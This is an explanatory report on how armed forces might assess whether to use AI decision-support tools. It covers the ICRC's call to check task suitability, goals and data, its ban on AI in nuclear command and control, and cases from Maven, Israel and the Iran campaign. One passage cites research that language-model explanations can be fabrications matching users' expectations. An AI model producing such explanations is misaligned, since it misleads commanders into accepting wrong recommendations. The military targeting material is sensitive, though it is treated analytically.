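# Whether to use a military AI decision-support tool at all: assessing the use case, and prohibiting AI in nuclear command and control

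## Decision-support tools and the recommendation to ask first whether to use them

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to give analyses, recommendations or predictions to a person, who then makes the decision. Armed forces use these tools for tasks ranging from planning equipment maintenance to proposing what to bomb. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have charged, through the Geneva Conventions, with protecting and assisting people affected by armed conflict. It has asked governments to decide whether to use such a tool at all before they work out how to use it. It has also named one use that governments must always rule out, which is the command and control of nuclear weapons.

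### What the tools do, and where they stop

An AI-DSS usually draws on several streams of data. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, of 11 April 2025, gives satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as examples. The output depends on the task. In logistics, it may be a forecast of which vehicles will need repair, or a plan for moving supplies. In a detention operation, it may be advice on whom to hold and for how long. When a planning staff compares courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses, a tool could estimate how long each plan would take and how the enemy might respond, and rank the plans accordingly. In targeting, the output may be a list of people or objects that the software has matched to a description of a target.

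The output of one such tool can become the input to another. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) gives an example with three tools: one classifies objects in drone footage as possible targets, a second runs simulations to recommend a weapon, and a third forecasts how the adversary would react to the strike. The ICRC worries that an early error in such a chain carries through to the later steps. Suppose each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All three would then be right together only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the second tool takes the first one's mistakes as input, the errors are not independent and the combined accuracy is harder to calculate, which is a reason to assess the chain as well as its parts.

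None of these systems releases a weapon, which distinguishes an AI-DSS from an autonomous weapon. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the organisation's law and policy blog, makes the same distinction between a decision-support tool, which proposes a military objective to a human operator, and an autonomous weapon, which can engage it on its own. The distinction depends on how the software is used, so the same image classifier can be part of an AI-DSS if its label goes to an analyst's screen, or part of an autonomous weapon if its label triggers the strike.

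People often describe the first of those arrangements as having a "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person decides. The phrase does not specify how well that person can judge. It covers both an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen and one who spends an hour checking it against other intelligence. The ICRC calls the first officer a "human rubber stamp" in its submission, and expects stress and time pressure to make such officers more common.

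A use case is one defined task, done by defined users in a defined setting, for which somebody proposes a tool. An example is helping the analysts of a brigade headquarters find armoured vehicles in daytime drone footage of open country, which is specific enough that a person could find out whether the tool is good at it. "Image recognition for the army" is too broad to be a use case.

### Who is using them

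*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) surveys the systems known as of September 2024 through three cases: the war between Russia and Ukraine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and Project Maven, an American programme that began by applying machine learning to drone footage. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have since entered the field. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

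Those contracts make the idea of a use case more important and harder to apply. A maintenance forecaster does one task, but a large language model can summarise repair logs and then draft courses of action, with no change to the software and perhaps without anyone noticing that the task has changed. Approval of the model would then cover tasks that nobody had assessed. If each use case must be assessed, drafting courses of action needs its own assessment.

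By 2026 the Pentagon was using AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They write that the department is focusing on planning, intelligence, operations and back-office work, with nuclear uses "taking a back seat", although work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear systems continues. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming them. He said the tools do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

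The assurance that a human decides is worth having, but it is true of every AI-DSS by definition. It distinguishes these tools from autonomous weapons but leaves open whether a given tool was a good idea. According to figures for Israel repeated by Arab News, human analysts used to identify roughly 50 targets in a year, and machine-learning systems reportedly raised that to a peak of 100 in a single day. If a single officer had to approve 100 proposals in a twelve-hour shift, each would get about seven minutes. More officers would allow more time for each proposal, but the assurance doesn't specify how many reviewers there are.

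Outsiders cannot easily tell what difference the tools make. During the Iran campaign, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike, so for now the case gives little support to either critics or defenders of these tools.

### Recommendation 9

The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI, and the ICRC's submission was its answer. An annex contains sixteen recommendations on AI-DSS. The ninth, under the heading "Restricting use cases", is where the ICRC puts the question of whether before the question of how. It addresses users, a word that in the annex covers military decision-makers and others who command the use of a system, and it asks them to check that:

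- the system suits the specific task and context;
- it has clear, well-defined goals;
- it has access to high-quality data.

The ICRC adds that AI-DSS may need to be excluded from some use cases altogether, and gives what it calls a clear example: such tools "must never be incorporated into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems". It also asks armed forces to use AI-DSS only for the tasks and contexts for which they have been specifically and rigorously tested and reviewed.

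The recommendation does not define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The term means the people, procedures, sensors and communication links a state uses to detect nuclear attack and to plan for, order and direct its nuclear forces. It includes early-warning sensors and planning staffs as well as the order to launch, and how much of it a prohibition should cover depends on the wording states choose.

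Recommendation 9 is advice, part of a set that the ICRC calls preliminary and non-exhaustive. The ICRC acknowledges that international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight and protects people affected by armed conflict, does not explicitly prohibit military AI. A state would not break a treaty merely by skipping the three checks, though the separate duty of legal review would apply to some of the same tools. The recommendation also sets no threshold for "high-quality" and leaves open what a commander should do when a tool passes two checks and only partly passes the third.

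Most of the recommendation's content comes from the 2024 report, and the submission cites page 65 of that report for both the checks and the nuclear exclusion. Under the heading "AI is not suited to all tasks", the ICRC observes that AI generally performs better with clear goals and good data, both of which tend to be lacking in war. Many of the judgements that IHL requires cannot be reduced to numbers, and adversaries work hard to deceive one another. The ICRC considers the tools better suited to tasks where the possible outcomes are finite and test data are more plentiful, such as managing one's own supplies. It concludes that parties to a conflict must carefully assess whether a tool suits the task and context, and that some areas may have to do without AI-DSS entirely, nuclear command and control being a clear example.

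The two texts are similar, with a few subtle differences. The 2024 report mentions clear goals and good data as part of an explanation of when AI works well, while the 2025 submission says users have to ensure them. Both call for an assessment of suitability, but only the submission places it before decisions about how to use the tool. However, the submission uses a weaker verb for this assessment, saying that users "should" carry it out, where the report says parties "must". Both texts use "must never" in the sentence on nuclear command and control.

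The ICRC's later documents give no sign that it has changed its position, though not all of them address the point. Its *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), written for the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, refers states to the same preliminary recommendations. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, from June 2026, repeats that AI should support human decisions and not replace them, but does not discuss nuclear command. In November 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for clear and binding international rules in a speech to the Security Council and said the ICRC was not asking for a halt to all military uses of AI, according to the news site El Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*.

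That last point fits the rest of the ICRC's position, which is less hostile to these tools than recommendation 9 alone might suggest. The ICRC writes in its submission that AI-DSS "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm" if people design and use them properly. In its examples, software could gather public information about where civilians are in a city, or track their movements and alert troops to their presence. It could also recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances, or help a planner choose the weapon that would do the least incidental damage. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, as one input into the commander's judgement of whether the attack would be proportionate.

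So refusing a tool can also harm civilians, as when the system would have spotted the families in a basement. The fair comparison is between what the staff would do with the tool and what they would do without it. This argument has a limit, because a tool's effects depend on the policy it is used to carry out. The ICRC warns in both the 2024 report and the working paper that if an armed force's targeting rules already break the law, an AI-DSS will reproduce the violations faster and on a larger scale.

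### A test and a prohibition

Recommendation 9 combines two different claims in one paragraph. The first is a conditional test that allows a tool only if it suits the task and has clear goals and good data. The second is a categorical exclusion that bars a tool from a domain regardless of how it would do in a case-by-case assessment.

Suppose a supplier presents trial results in which its software makes a tenth as many errors as human staff. An assessor applying the conditional test would want this kind of evidence. The assessor might doubt how the supplier ran the trial, but the better the results, the more they count in the tool's favour. Under the categorical exclusion the results are irrelevant, and the assessor can reject the tool without reading them.

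The two claims therefore need different defences. Someone who defends the test need only show that tools sometimes fail in ways the checks would reveal, and that those failures would be worse than the burden of checking. Someone who defends the exclusion has to explain why good evidence for a tool should make no difference. Perhaps no feasible trial could give enough assurance in that domain, or perhaps the harm does not depend on the error rate. They also have to accept losing any good a sound tool might have done there.

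The ICRC's text offers nuclear command and control as an example of a domain for which AI may be unsuitable, which makes the exclusion look like a result of assessing suitability. But such a result would be provisional. If AI decision-support systems are unfit for nuclear command because the data are poor, better data ought to reopen the question, and "never" is too strong. Justifying "never" requires a further premise, which the passage on suitability does not state. The argument as written is therefore incomplete, though its conclusion may still be right.

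People can accept either of the ICRC's claims without the other. A nuclear planner might welcome the three checks and want to apply them to nuclear command too. Others find the checks too lax even for conventional war. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, an advocacy group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews, calls for states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. This moratorium differs from both of the ICRC's claims because a supplier could not end it by improving the software, yet it is meant to be temporary, unlike a permanent exclusion.

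### The order of the questions

For someone with an actual proposal on the desk, all this comes down to a sequence.

1. **Is the use excluded outright?** A tool for operating a chemical weapon is unlawful however well it works, because the weapon is. The ICRC would add nuclear command and control, and also (in recommendation 10) target recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. A yes here ends the matter.
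2. **Is the task suitable?** Forecasting spare parts and inferring what an enemy commander intends are different kinds of problem, and the same supplier may offer software for both.
3. **Are the goals clear?** Somebody has to be able to state what a correct output would be.
4. **Are the data adequate?** They have to resemble the conditions in which the tool will work, including an opponent who is trying to fool it.
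5. **Does the tool work with its users?** An accurate system can still lead tired people into bad decisions.
6. **What follows?** The assessor can adopt the tool, restrict it to a narrower use case or refuse it, and has to settle what would reopen the decision.

The questions are in this order partly to save effort. The early ones need little more than an honest description of the proposal, while the fifth needs trials with real staff, which would be wasted on a tool that should not be used at all. The order also matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. Nobody can tell whether data are representative before knowing what task they are for, and a high test score means little if the tool was designed for the wrong task.

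In this sequence, a proposal to use a tool in nuclear command and control would be rejected at the first question. Whether that exclusion is justified is best examined last, because the argument for it draws on what the other checks reveal about how tools behave when the goal is hard to define and there are almost no real examples, and how people respond to a machine's advice when they have only minutes to act.

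## Defining the task and checking that its goals can be stated

An assessor who has found no outright exclusion still needs a written description of the task to judge whether a tool suits it. Product descriptions are not much help, because they often cover several tasks at once. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of mostly American systems for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and found that developers often advertise one product for awareness, planning and prediction.

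### Writing the use case down

A usable description covers the decision that the output feeds, the person who makes it, the setting and time available, and the uses that are off limits. For a brigade headquarters that wants help finding armoured vehicles, it might run as follows:

- the decision is whether to report a vehicle to the brigade's intelligence officer;
- an imagery analyst makes it, with about two minutes for each object the software marks;
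- the setting is daytime drone footage of open country;
- nobody may use the tool at night or over towns, pass its marks to the artillery as targets, or treat unmarked ground as empty.

Each prohibition in the last line forbids a step that would seem natural under pressure. Treating unmarked ground as empty is probably the easiest of these steps to overlook. An analyst who uses the tool to find vehicles may never think of using it to declare a road safe, but an officer planning a convoy might.

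The user matters as much as the software. Probasco and colleagues argue, for example, that nobody could responsibly take a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer and give it to a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice what the summary has missed or made up. The procedure around a tool can change too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, cites reporting that staff checked the output of Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems extensively before October 2023 and much less afterwards; one source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". If a written use case includes the review step, dropping the step creates a new use case, which needs its own assessment.

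How finely to divide a task is a matter of judgement, but "planning air strikes" is too coarse because it includes tasks that deserve quite different answers about whether to use AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, examine the 72-hour cycle in which American planners turn a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. They leave the first stage, setting objectives, out of their proposal because it is mainly strategic planning. When planners choose weapons for each target, software would gather information on the available weapons, aircraft and crews, and people would still plan the mission. Assigning and scheduling the aircraft seems to them an ideal job for a machine, since parcel companies solve the same kind of problem every day. The system does not exist yet, so the proposal shows how to divide the work but not how well a tool would do it.

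### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Jon Lindsay, offers a way to sort these tasks. It breaks a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Data come from the world. Prediction, in the statistical sense used here, means filling in missing information from available information, so it includes naming the object in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Action then changes the world and produces new data.

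A later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), illustrates the difference with an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

The military version has the same structure with worse consequences. Suppose a tool puts the probability that an object is an enemy armoured vehicle at 80 per cent, and the alternative is a civilian truck. Let *B* be the value of destroying the armoured vehicle and *L* the harm of destroying the truck. If *p* is the probability of an armoured vehicle, an officer who simply weighs the two will strike when

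*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

An officer who considers the mistake three times as bad as the success is good needs a probability above 75 per cent to strike, while one who considers it nine times as bad needs more than 90 per cent. Given the same prediction between those thresholds, the first officer strikes and the second holds fire. A more accurate classifier would not determine which ratio is right. International humanitarian law narrows the choice by obliging an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it sets no numerical threshold.

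Goldfarb and Lindsay say that a military organisation exercises judgment when it sets positive objectives and negative limits, such as rules of engagement. They call judgment "defined" when people can specify it once, in advance, for many similar cases, and "difficult" when each case needs a fresh decision about what matters. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, while for diabetes or depression the right course depends on the patient.

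Combining this with the supply of data gives four verdicts:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

AI does well in logistics and administration because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them records and rules. Strategy and command have neither good data nor settled goals. Automation risk arises when a machine has a precise goal but poor information, so it efficiently carries out mistakes. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is an autonomous weapon that fires on noncombatants or friendly troops. Decision support proper falls under human-machine teaming, which they warn takes a lot of work because people have to guide the software, audit it and notice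 when the data no longer fit the mission.

The table is based on reasoning about the economics of commercial AI, with military examples added, not on a count of tools that succeeded or failed. Its examples are also whole branches of military activity, such as intelligence, which includes both counting trucks and predicting what a general will do next. Those tasks belong in different boxes, so an assessor should use the table to classify the written use case rather than the department that wants the tool.

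### Limits on scope

The two papers by Probasco and colleagues list four things to look for in a tool's scope. This list partly overlaps with the table but also covers problems that the table leaves out.

A model that learned from one setting is likely to fail in a meaningfully different one, a problem that engineers call distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues cite research on finding flooded buildings in overhead images, where a model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. So a task can move out of the favourable corner of the table even if the software hasn't changed.

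Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions of what people will do. A ballistic missile's impact point follows from its trajectory. Weather also obeys known physics, and instruments record it in enormous detail, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions follow no comparable laws, and nobody can observe intentions directly. They want extra scrutiny for any tool whose predictions are not based on both physical laws and directly applicable data.

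Probasco and colleagues' third concern is a tool with no fixed task. Some early demonstrations presented a language model as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a drone. They worry that operators can't tell from a conversational interface which tasks have been tested. They do not object in principle to using language models in decision support.

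The last item is uncertainty that no data can remove. Someone who tosses a fair coin a million times will know very precisely how often heads comes up, but still won't be able to predict the next toss. The coin looks like an excellent candidate for automation by the standards of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, because the data are unlimited and the goal is perfectly clear. The table therefore needs a further condition, that the data must carry information about the particular thing one wants to know.

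An opponent makes prediction harder. In rock, paper, scissors, no tool can be right more than a third of the time on average against someone who chooses at random. If the opponent plays rock half the time, a tool that always predicts rock will be right half the time, until the opponent notices and changes strategy. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that in war, too, a clever adversary will change the problem once a system becomes good at solving it.

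The wording of an output can hide or reveal this uncertainty. The 2024 paper contrasts a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one showing that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second version prompts the user to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. A written use case can require outputs to be worded in the second way.

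### Testing whether the goals are clear

The ICRC gives no method for checking that a tool's goals are clear, but two questions cover most of that check. The first is whether the people who want the tool can specify the desired outcome and its limits before they see any output. The second is whether what they intend to measure represents the outcome they want.

An inexpensive way to check whether the goal is clear is to have two qualified officers separately mark the same fifty sample outputs right or wrong. If they mostly agree, the goal is probably clear enough to build on. If they disagree about whether a recommended plan was good, the supplier cannot have trained the software to produce good plans, because nobody has settled what a good plan is. The officers should also write down which outcomes would be unacceptable even if the tool achieved its objective. For example, a route planner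 told to deliver ammunition by dawn will not avoid the road past the hospital unless someone enters that limit.

Even a precisely stated goal can be the wrong one. Organisations measure what they can count, which is often a proxy for an aim that is harder to observe. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, notes that commanders want faster and better decisions, but that only speed is easy to measure. Lindsay adds that military goals tend to be ambiguous, contested and changing, so armed forces fall back on measuring their own performance.

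The most important proxy here is the number of targets produced. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, 20 people in one American corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the AI-assisted campaign against Iran. Both figures measure volume, not how many of the targets were correct or what striking them achieved.

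A targeting cell can propose more targets while the value of its work falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell proposes ten targets a day, of which nine are valid, and that with a new tool it proposes a hundred a day, of which seventy are valid. The number of valid targets rises nearly eightfold, but mistakes rise from one a day to thirty. If each valid target adds one point and each mistaken one subtracts three, the cell's daily contribution falls from plus six (9 − 3) to minus twenty (70 − 90). A commander who tracks only the number of proposed targets would see a tenfold increase and miss this decline.

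This calculation still assumes that every valid target is worth striking. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that the United States failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its highly advanced military, and that better tactics do not necessarily produce better strategy. An accurate list of valid targets can therefore be a poor proxy for the political purpose of a war, and no targeting tool can fix that. An assessor can still insist that the stated goal account for the harm caused by errors, and refuse to accept volume or speed as evidence that the tool serves its purpose.

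### Five candidates

At this stage a use case can go forward to the data check, either as proposed or in a narrower form, or it can stop. Probasco and colleagues mention all but the last of the following as proposed or existing uses. The last is a more specific version of their question about what the enemy will do.

Predictive maintenance passes this check. A mechanic or maintenance officer decides which vehicles to inspect this week, and it becomes clear fairly soon whether a part was about to fail. The threshold for inspection can be set in advance with the same arithmetic as before. If a breakdown on the road costs twenty times as much as an inspection, and inspecting the vehicle prevents it, then inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5 per cent. The goal has to include the cost of needless inspections, or else the supplier could catch every failure by flagging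 every truck. The most likely problem is a context shift, when a fleet that has spent years on peacetime roads goes to war in a desert.

Line-of-sight mapping is an even easier case. The tool works out which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can and cannot see. The answer depends on geometry, not on what the enemy wants, and a soldier can check it by standing at the spot. The use case passes if the terrain model is current, because a collapsed building changes the view. An assessor might also ask whether the job needs machine learning, since ordinary geometric software could do it. The use case covers only where a sniper could see from, and finding where the sniper actually is would be a different and much harder task.

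Vehicle recognition in imagery is approved only in the narrow form described for the brigade headquarters. Pfaff calls it a puzzle, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's term for a problem with a right answer. An analyst can, at least in principle, find out whether the object was a tank, and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a classifier trained on winter or European scenes may fail to find tanks in a desert, so the approval has to name the terrain and season. It also has to name the recipient of the labels, because the decision to attack a tank depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve, which the tool does not assess. If the labels start to be used to compile a strike list, the use case moves towards the category Goldfarb and Lindsay call automation risk.

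Tools should stop forecasting a plan's chance of success, at least as a single percentage. The staff may not agree on whether "success" means taking the bridge, taking it with few losses or taking it without alienating the town. Feedback is also poor, because the commander carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. Pfaff observes that a failed plan may still have been the best available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Checking the percentages would take a long run of comparable plans. If plans that a tool rates at 70 per cent really succeed half the time, there is still about a 17 per cent chance that seven or more out of ten will succeed, making the tool look accurate.

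Such forecasts may still be worth using. Armed forces have run campaign models for decades, although few tactical or operational models without a basis in physics have ever been adequately validated, according to research cited by Probasco and colleagues. Planners still find the models useful for organising their thoughts and testing their assumptions. This supports a narrower use case, in which the software estimates fuel consumption, travel times and weapon ranges, or lists the assumptions behind each course of action. It doesn't support putting "72 per cent" next to one plan and "64 per cent" next to another, because a tired commander will pick the larger number.

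Predicting whether an enemy leader intends to attack fails more completely, even though the goal seems clear. Outsiders cannot observe the leader's intent, the leader has every reason to disguise it, and the leader may not have decided yet, in which case there is nothing to predict. Pfaff, again following Kay and King, calls such problems mysteries. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but argues that nobody can rely on it for judgment and that it will not eliminate strategic surprise.

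Part of the forecasting half of Brenner's view is worth keeping. If a tool predicts whether troops will cross a particular border within fourteen days, an organisation can score its predictions over time against what happens. Software that collects evidence for and against several explanations of the enemy's behaviour could also be worth assessing. Each would be a new use case with its own description, and neither would justify presenting a tool's output as knowledge of the leader's mind.

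### What general-purpose models change

A sceptic could reply that these verdicts apply to an older technology. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about systems that learned one kind of prediction from a large, orderly dataset. The general-purpose models of 2026 read messy reports, draw on wide background knowledge, work through long arguments and draft plans in plain language. *Agentic Warfare*, published by Scale AI, which sells such systems to the military, describes agents that run millions of simulations and optimise courses of action "to maximize the probability of victory".

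Part of this objection is correct. In a 2023 article, Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning, and argues that war complicates all of them. Two of the conditions are that the task has well-defined inputs and outputs, and that it needs no long chains of reasoning based on diverse background knowledge or common sense. General-purpose models have plainly loosened both requirements. A staff that once needed a structured database before software could help may now be able to hand over a folder of reports. Tasks in the table's lower row, such as intelligence and planning, are therefore more promising than they looked in 2020. An assessor who refuses a summarising tool merely because its inputs are unstructured is relying on outdated advice.

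Other conditions on the list have not changed in the same way. The task should provide clear feedback on definable goals, and what the model has to learn should not change quickly. Even with a better model, the commander does not find out what would have happened under the rejected plan, and the enemy can still adapt. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also preferred tasks for which nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision, but commanders routinely demand one. Language models do produce explanations, but Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that these can be fabrications that match the user's expectations and can lead people to accept wrong recommendations.

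A system can maximise the probability of victory, in Scale AI's phrase, only after somebody has defined victory, including how many soldiers and civilians may die for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this kind of decision judgment. Lindsay argues that the new text-generating models still perform prediction, because they fill in missing words much as a classifier fills in a missing label. In his 2024 paper, he writes that AI "cannot make" the judgment of what is worth killing and dying for.

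That claim may be too strong. A model that has read a commander's guidance and past decisions could predict quite well which trade-offs the commander would choose, and in routine cases its guess might be more consistent than the commander's own answer on a bad day. If so, the distinction between prediction and judgment does not set a fixed limit on what software can output. But predicting a commander's choice does not give the software the authority to make it. In an unprecedented situation, there may also be no settled preference to predict, because the commander works out what matters by deliberating. The argument for keeping judgment with people would then rest on responsibility at least as much as ability, which makes it less vulnerable to improvements in the models.

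Pfaff agrees that reliability scores mean little for plans and estimates of intent, but he does not conclude that armed forces should avoid using AI for them. He would judge people and machines together by how well they fit their environment. They should present relevant information intelligibly, produce plausible explanations, and revise those explanations as feedback arrives. He does not expect them to succeed every time, just as predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase.

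This works best where attempts are frequent and failures do little harm. A staff that revises its picture of a supply route every six hours can learn whether the tool helps, but a government wondering whether an enemy leader is about to invade gets very few attempts, and one failure may be ruinous. Pfaff's measures also come mostly from repeated use, so someone deciding whether to adopt a tool would need to run exercises to get them. The measures are a reason to approve more planning tools for trial, with people free to challenge the output, but they do not justify the single percentage or the claim to read a leader's mind.

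Published advice on the newest systems remains cautious about language models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to expand decision support quickly, but in their July 2026 proposals they give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to release to partner countries. Testing is needed to learn how language models behave when running a simulated war. For the present check, each task that a staff gives to a language model still needs its own approval.

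### Why institutions matter

Lindsay argued in 2023 that commercial AI works because it operates inside institutions: shared technical standards, enforceable contracts, stable ways of collecting data, and companies that more or less know what they want. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak, and the fighting damages them further, so even better models might disappoint military buyers. How far a task can be automated therefore depends on how much institutions already structure it. He expects AI to be most useful to militaries in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and administration.

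This answers much of the objection about general-purpose models, because the obstacle lies outside the model. A more capable model would not make two allied headquarters agree on an objective. Later evidence is consistent with this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the software for their proposed tools poses no new problem, and that the main obstacle is access to the armed forces' own data, much of which individual units hold in slides and spreadsheets.

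The success of targeting software is harder to reconcile with Lindsay's argument. He joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be, and within three years American commanders were using AI to help plan thousands of strikes. He can fairly reply that targeting in a large headquarters is a bureaucratic process, with folders, lists, approvals and a daily cycle, and that his article already allowed for automation wherever war has such routines. But assessors risk calling a task institutionalised only after a tool has succeeded at it. To be useful, the argument needs signs they can look for before the tool arrives: written standards, agreed forms, a repeated cycle, and a named person who settles disputes about the goal.

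Lindsay leaves to further research whether AI will work differently in war or whether war will take on a form that suits AI. Nobody yet knows how far a model that can read disorderly documents reduces the need for orderly ones. The argument also lacks a comparison between the tool and the staff it would assist, who face the same uncertainty and the same disagreements about objectives. A mediocre forecast could still be better than a bad human guess, but only a trial would show whether it is.

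Strong institutions can also serve bad purposes. Lindsay thinks AI may be especially effective when used by authoritarian governments that combine surveillance with internal security operations. A regime that has agreed on whom to watch and kept years of records on them has plentiful data and a very clear goal. A tool for finding dissidents could pass every test of clarity described here, so an assessor has to ask separately whether the goal is lawful and whether anyone should pursue it.

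## Checking whether the data support the tool's outputs

Once the goal is clear, an assessor has to find out whether the data contain enough information to reach it. This means examining three sets of data: the training data engineers use to build the model, the test data they use to measure its performance, and the live inputs, such as drone footage, that the tool works on in service. Flaws in the test data can hide flaws in the other two, so a good test score isn't enough to show that the data are adequate.

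Probasco and colleagues ask whether the training data substantiate the system's conclusions, how people collected the data, how often they update them, and what irregularities the data might contain. For a written use case, an assessor can turn this into five questions:

- Where did the data come from?
- Do they represent the place, the people and the enemy in the use case?
- How old are they?
- Who could have falsified them?
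- How many examples do they contain of the thing the tool should find or predict?

### Where the data came from

Project Maven's first models had learned to recognise wedding-cake tiers, bridal veils and grooms' suits before engineers adapted them for the battlefield. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says the models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. When the team first tried the software on operations, in Somalia, it was "picking up everything", she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Operators later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI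 Warfare*.

Those errors were obvious, but problems with where data came from are harder to see in a system with many inputs. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on significantly more since. Nobody can inspect that many sources equally closely, but an assessor can ask which of them determine the output for this use case.

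Data sources also cover some places and forces better than others. Probasco and colleagues point out that friendly units with poor communications may not report their positions accurately, while another platform sends a great many readings from one small area. Some adversaries are also better at hiding than others. Suppose two valleys contain the same number of enemy vehicles, and drones spend ten hours over the first and two over the second. If sightings rise in proportion to flying time, the map will show five times as many in the first valley. A commander who then sends more drones there will get even more sightings. The commander can't tell from the screen that this isn't a real concentration of enemy forces, unless the display also shows how long drones spent over each valley.

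The labels that give the right answers for training and test images also need checking, because the people who add them make mistakes. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked each frame in a public collection of images for finding landmines on the ground. They found mines without labels, labels without mines, and one group of test images in which the labels for two types of mine were swapped. Correcting the labels raised the scores of one family of detectors by about 15 to 20 percentage points on familiar scenes. Fixing the swapped labels raised its average score on unfamiliar scenes by about 25 points. These errors made the detectors look worse than they were, but if training and test labels contained the same mistakes, a detector could look better than it was. Having a second person relabel a random sample would reveal many such errors with little work.

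### When conditions differ from training

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers in the training data, P_T(*x*, *y*), and the one in the live data, P_D(*x*, *y*). Here *x* is an input, such as an image or a radar echo, and *y* is the correct answer for it. For example, the background may change, so that the same tank looks different, or tanks may become rarer.

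Users may not notice a shift, because the tool keeps producing outputs in the same format. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains the difficulty for radar, where changes in clutter, the unwanted echoes from the surroundings, can make a detector perform worse. Engineers don't have the correct answer for each echo that a radar in service receives, so they can't calculate the detector's error rate and have to estimate it from unlabelled data.

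*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven's models dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan, where people walked over dusty yellow ground, to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where they walked in front of thick green jungle. The review does not define success, so these figures are better evidence that performance fell sharply than of exactly how far it fell.

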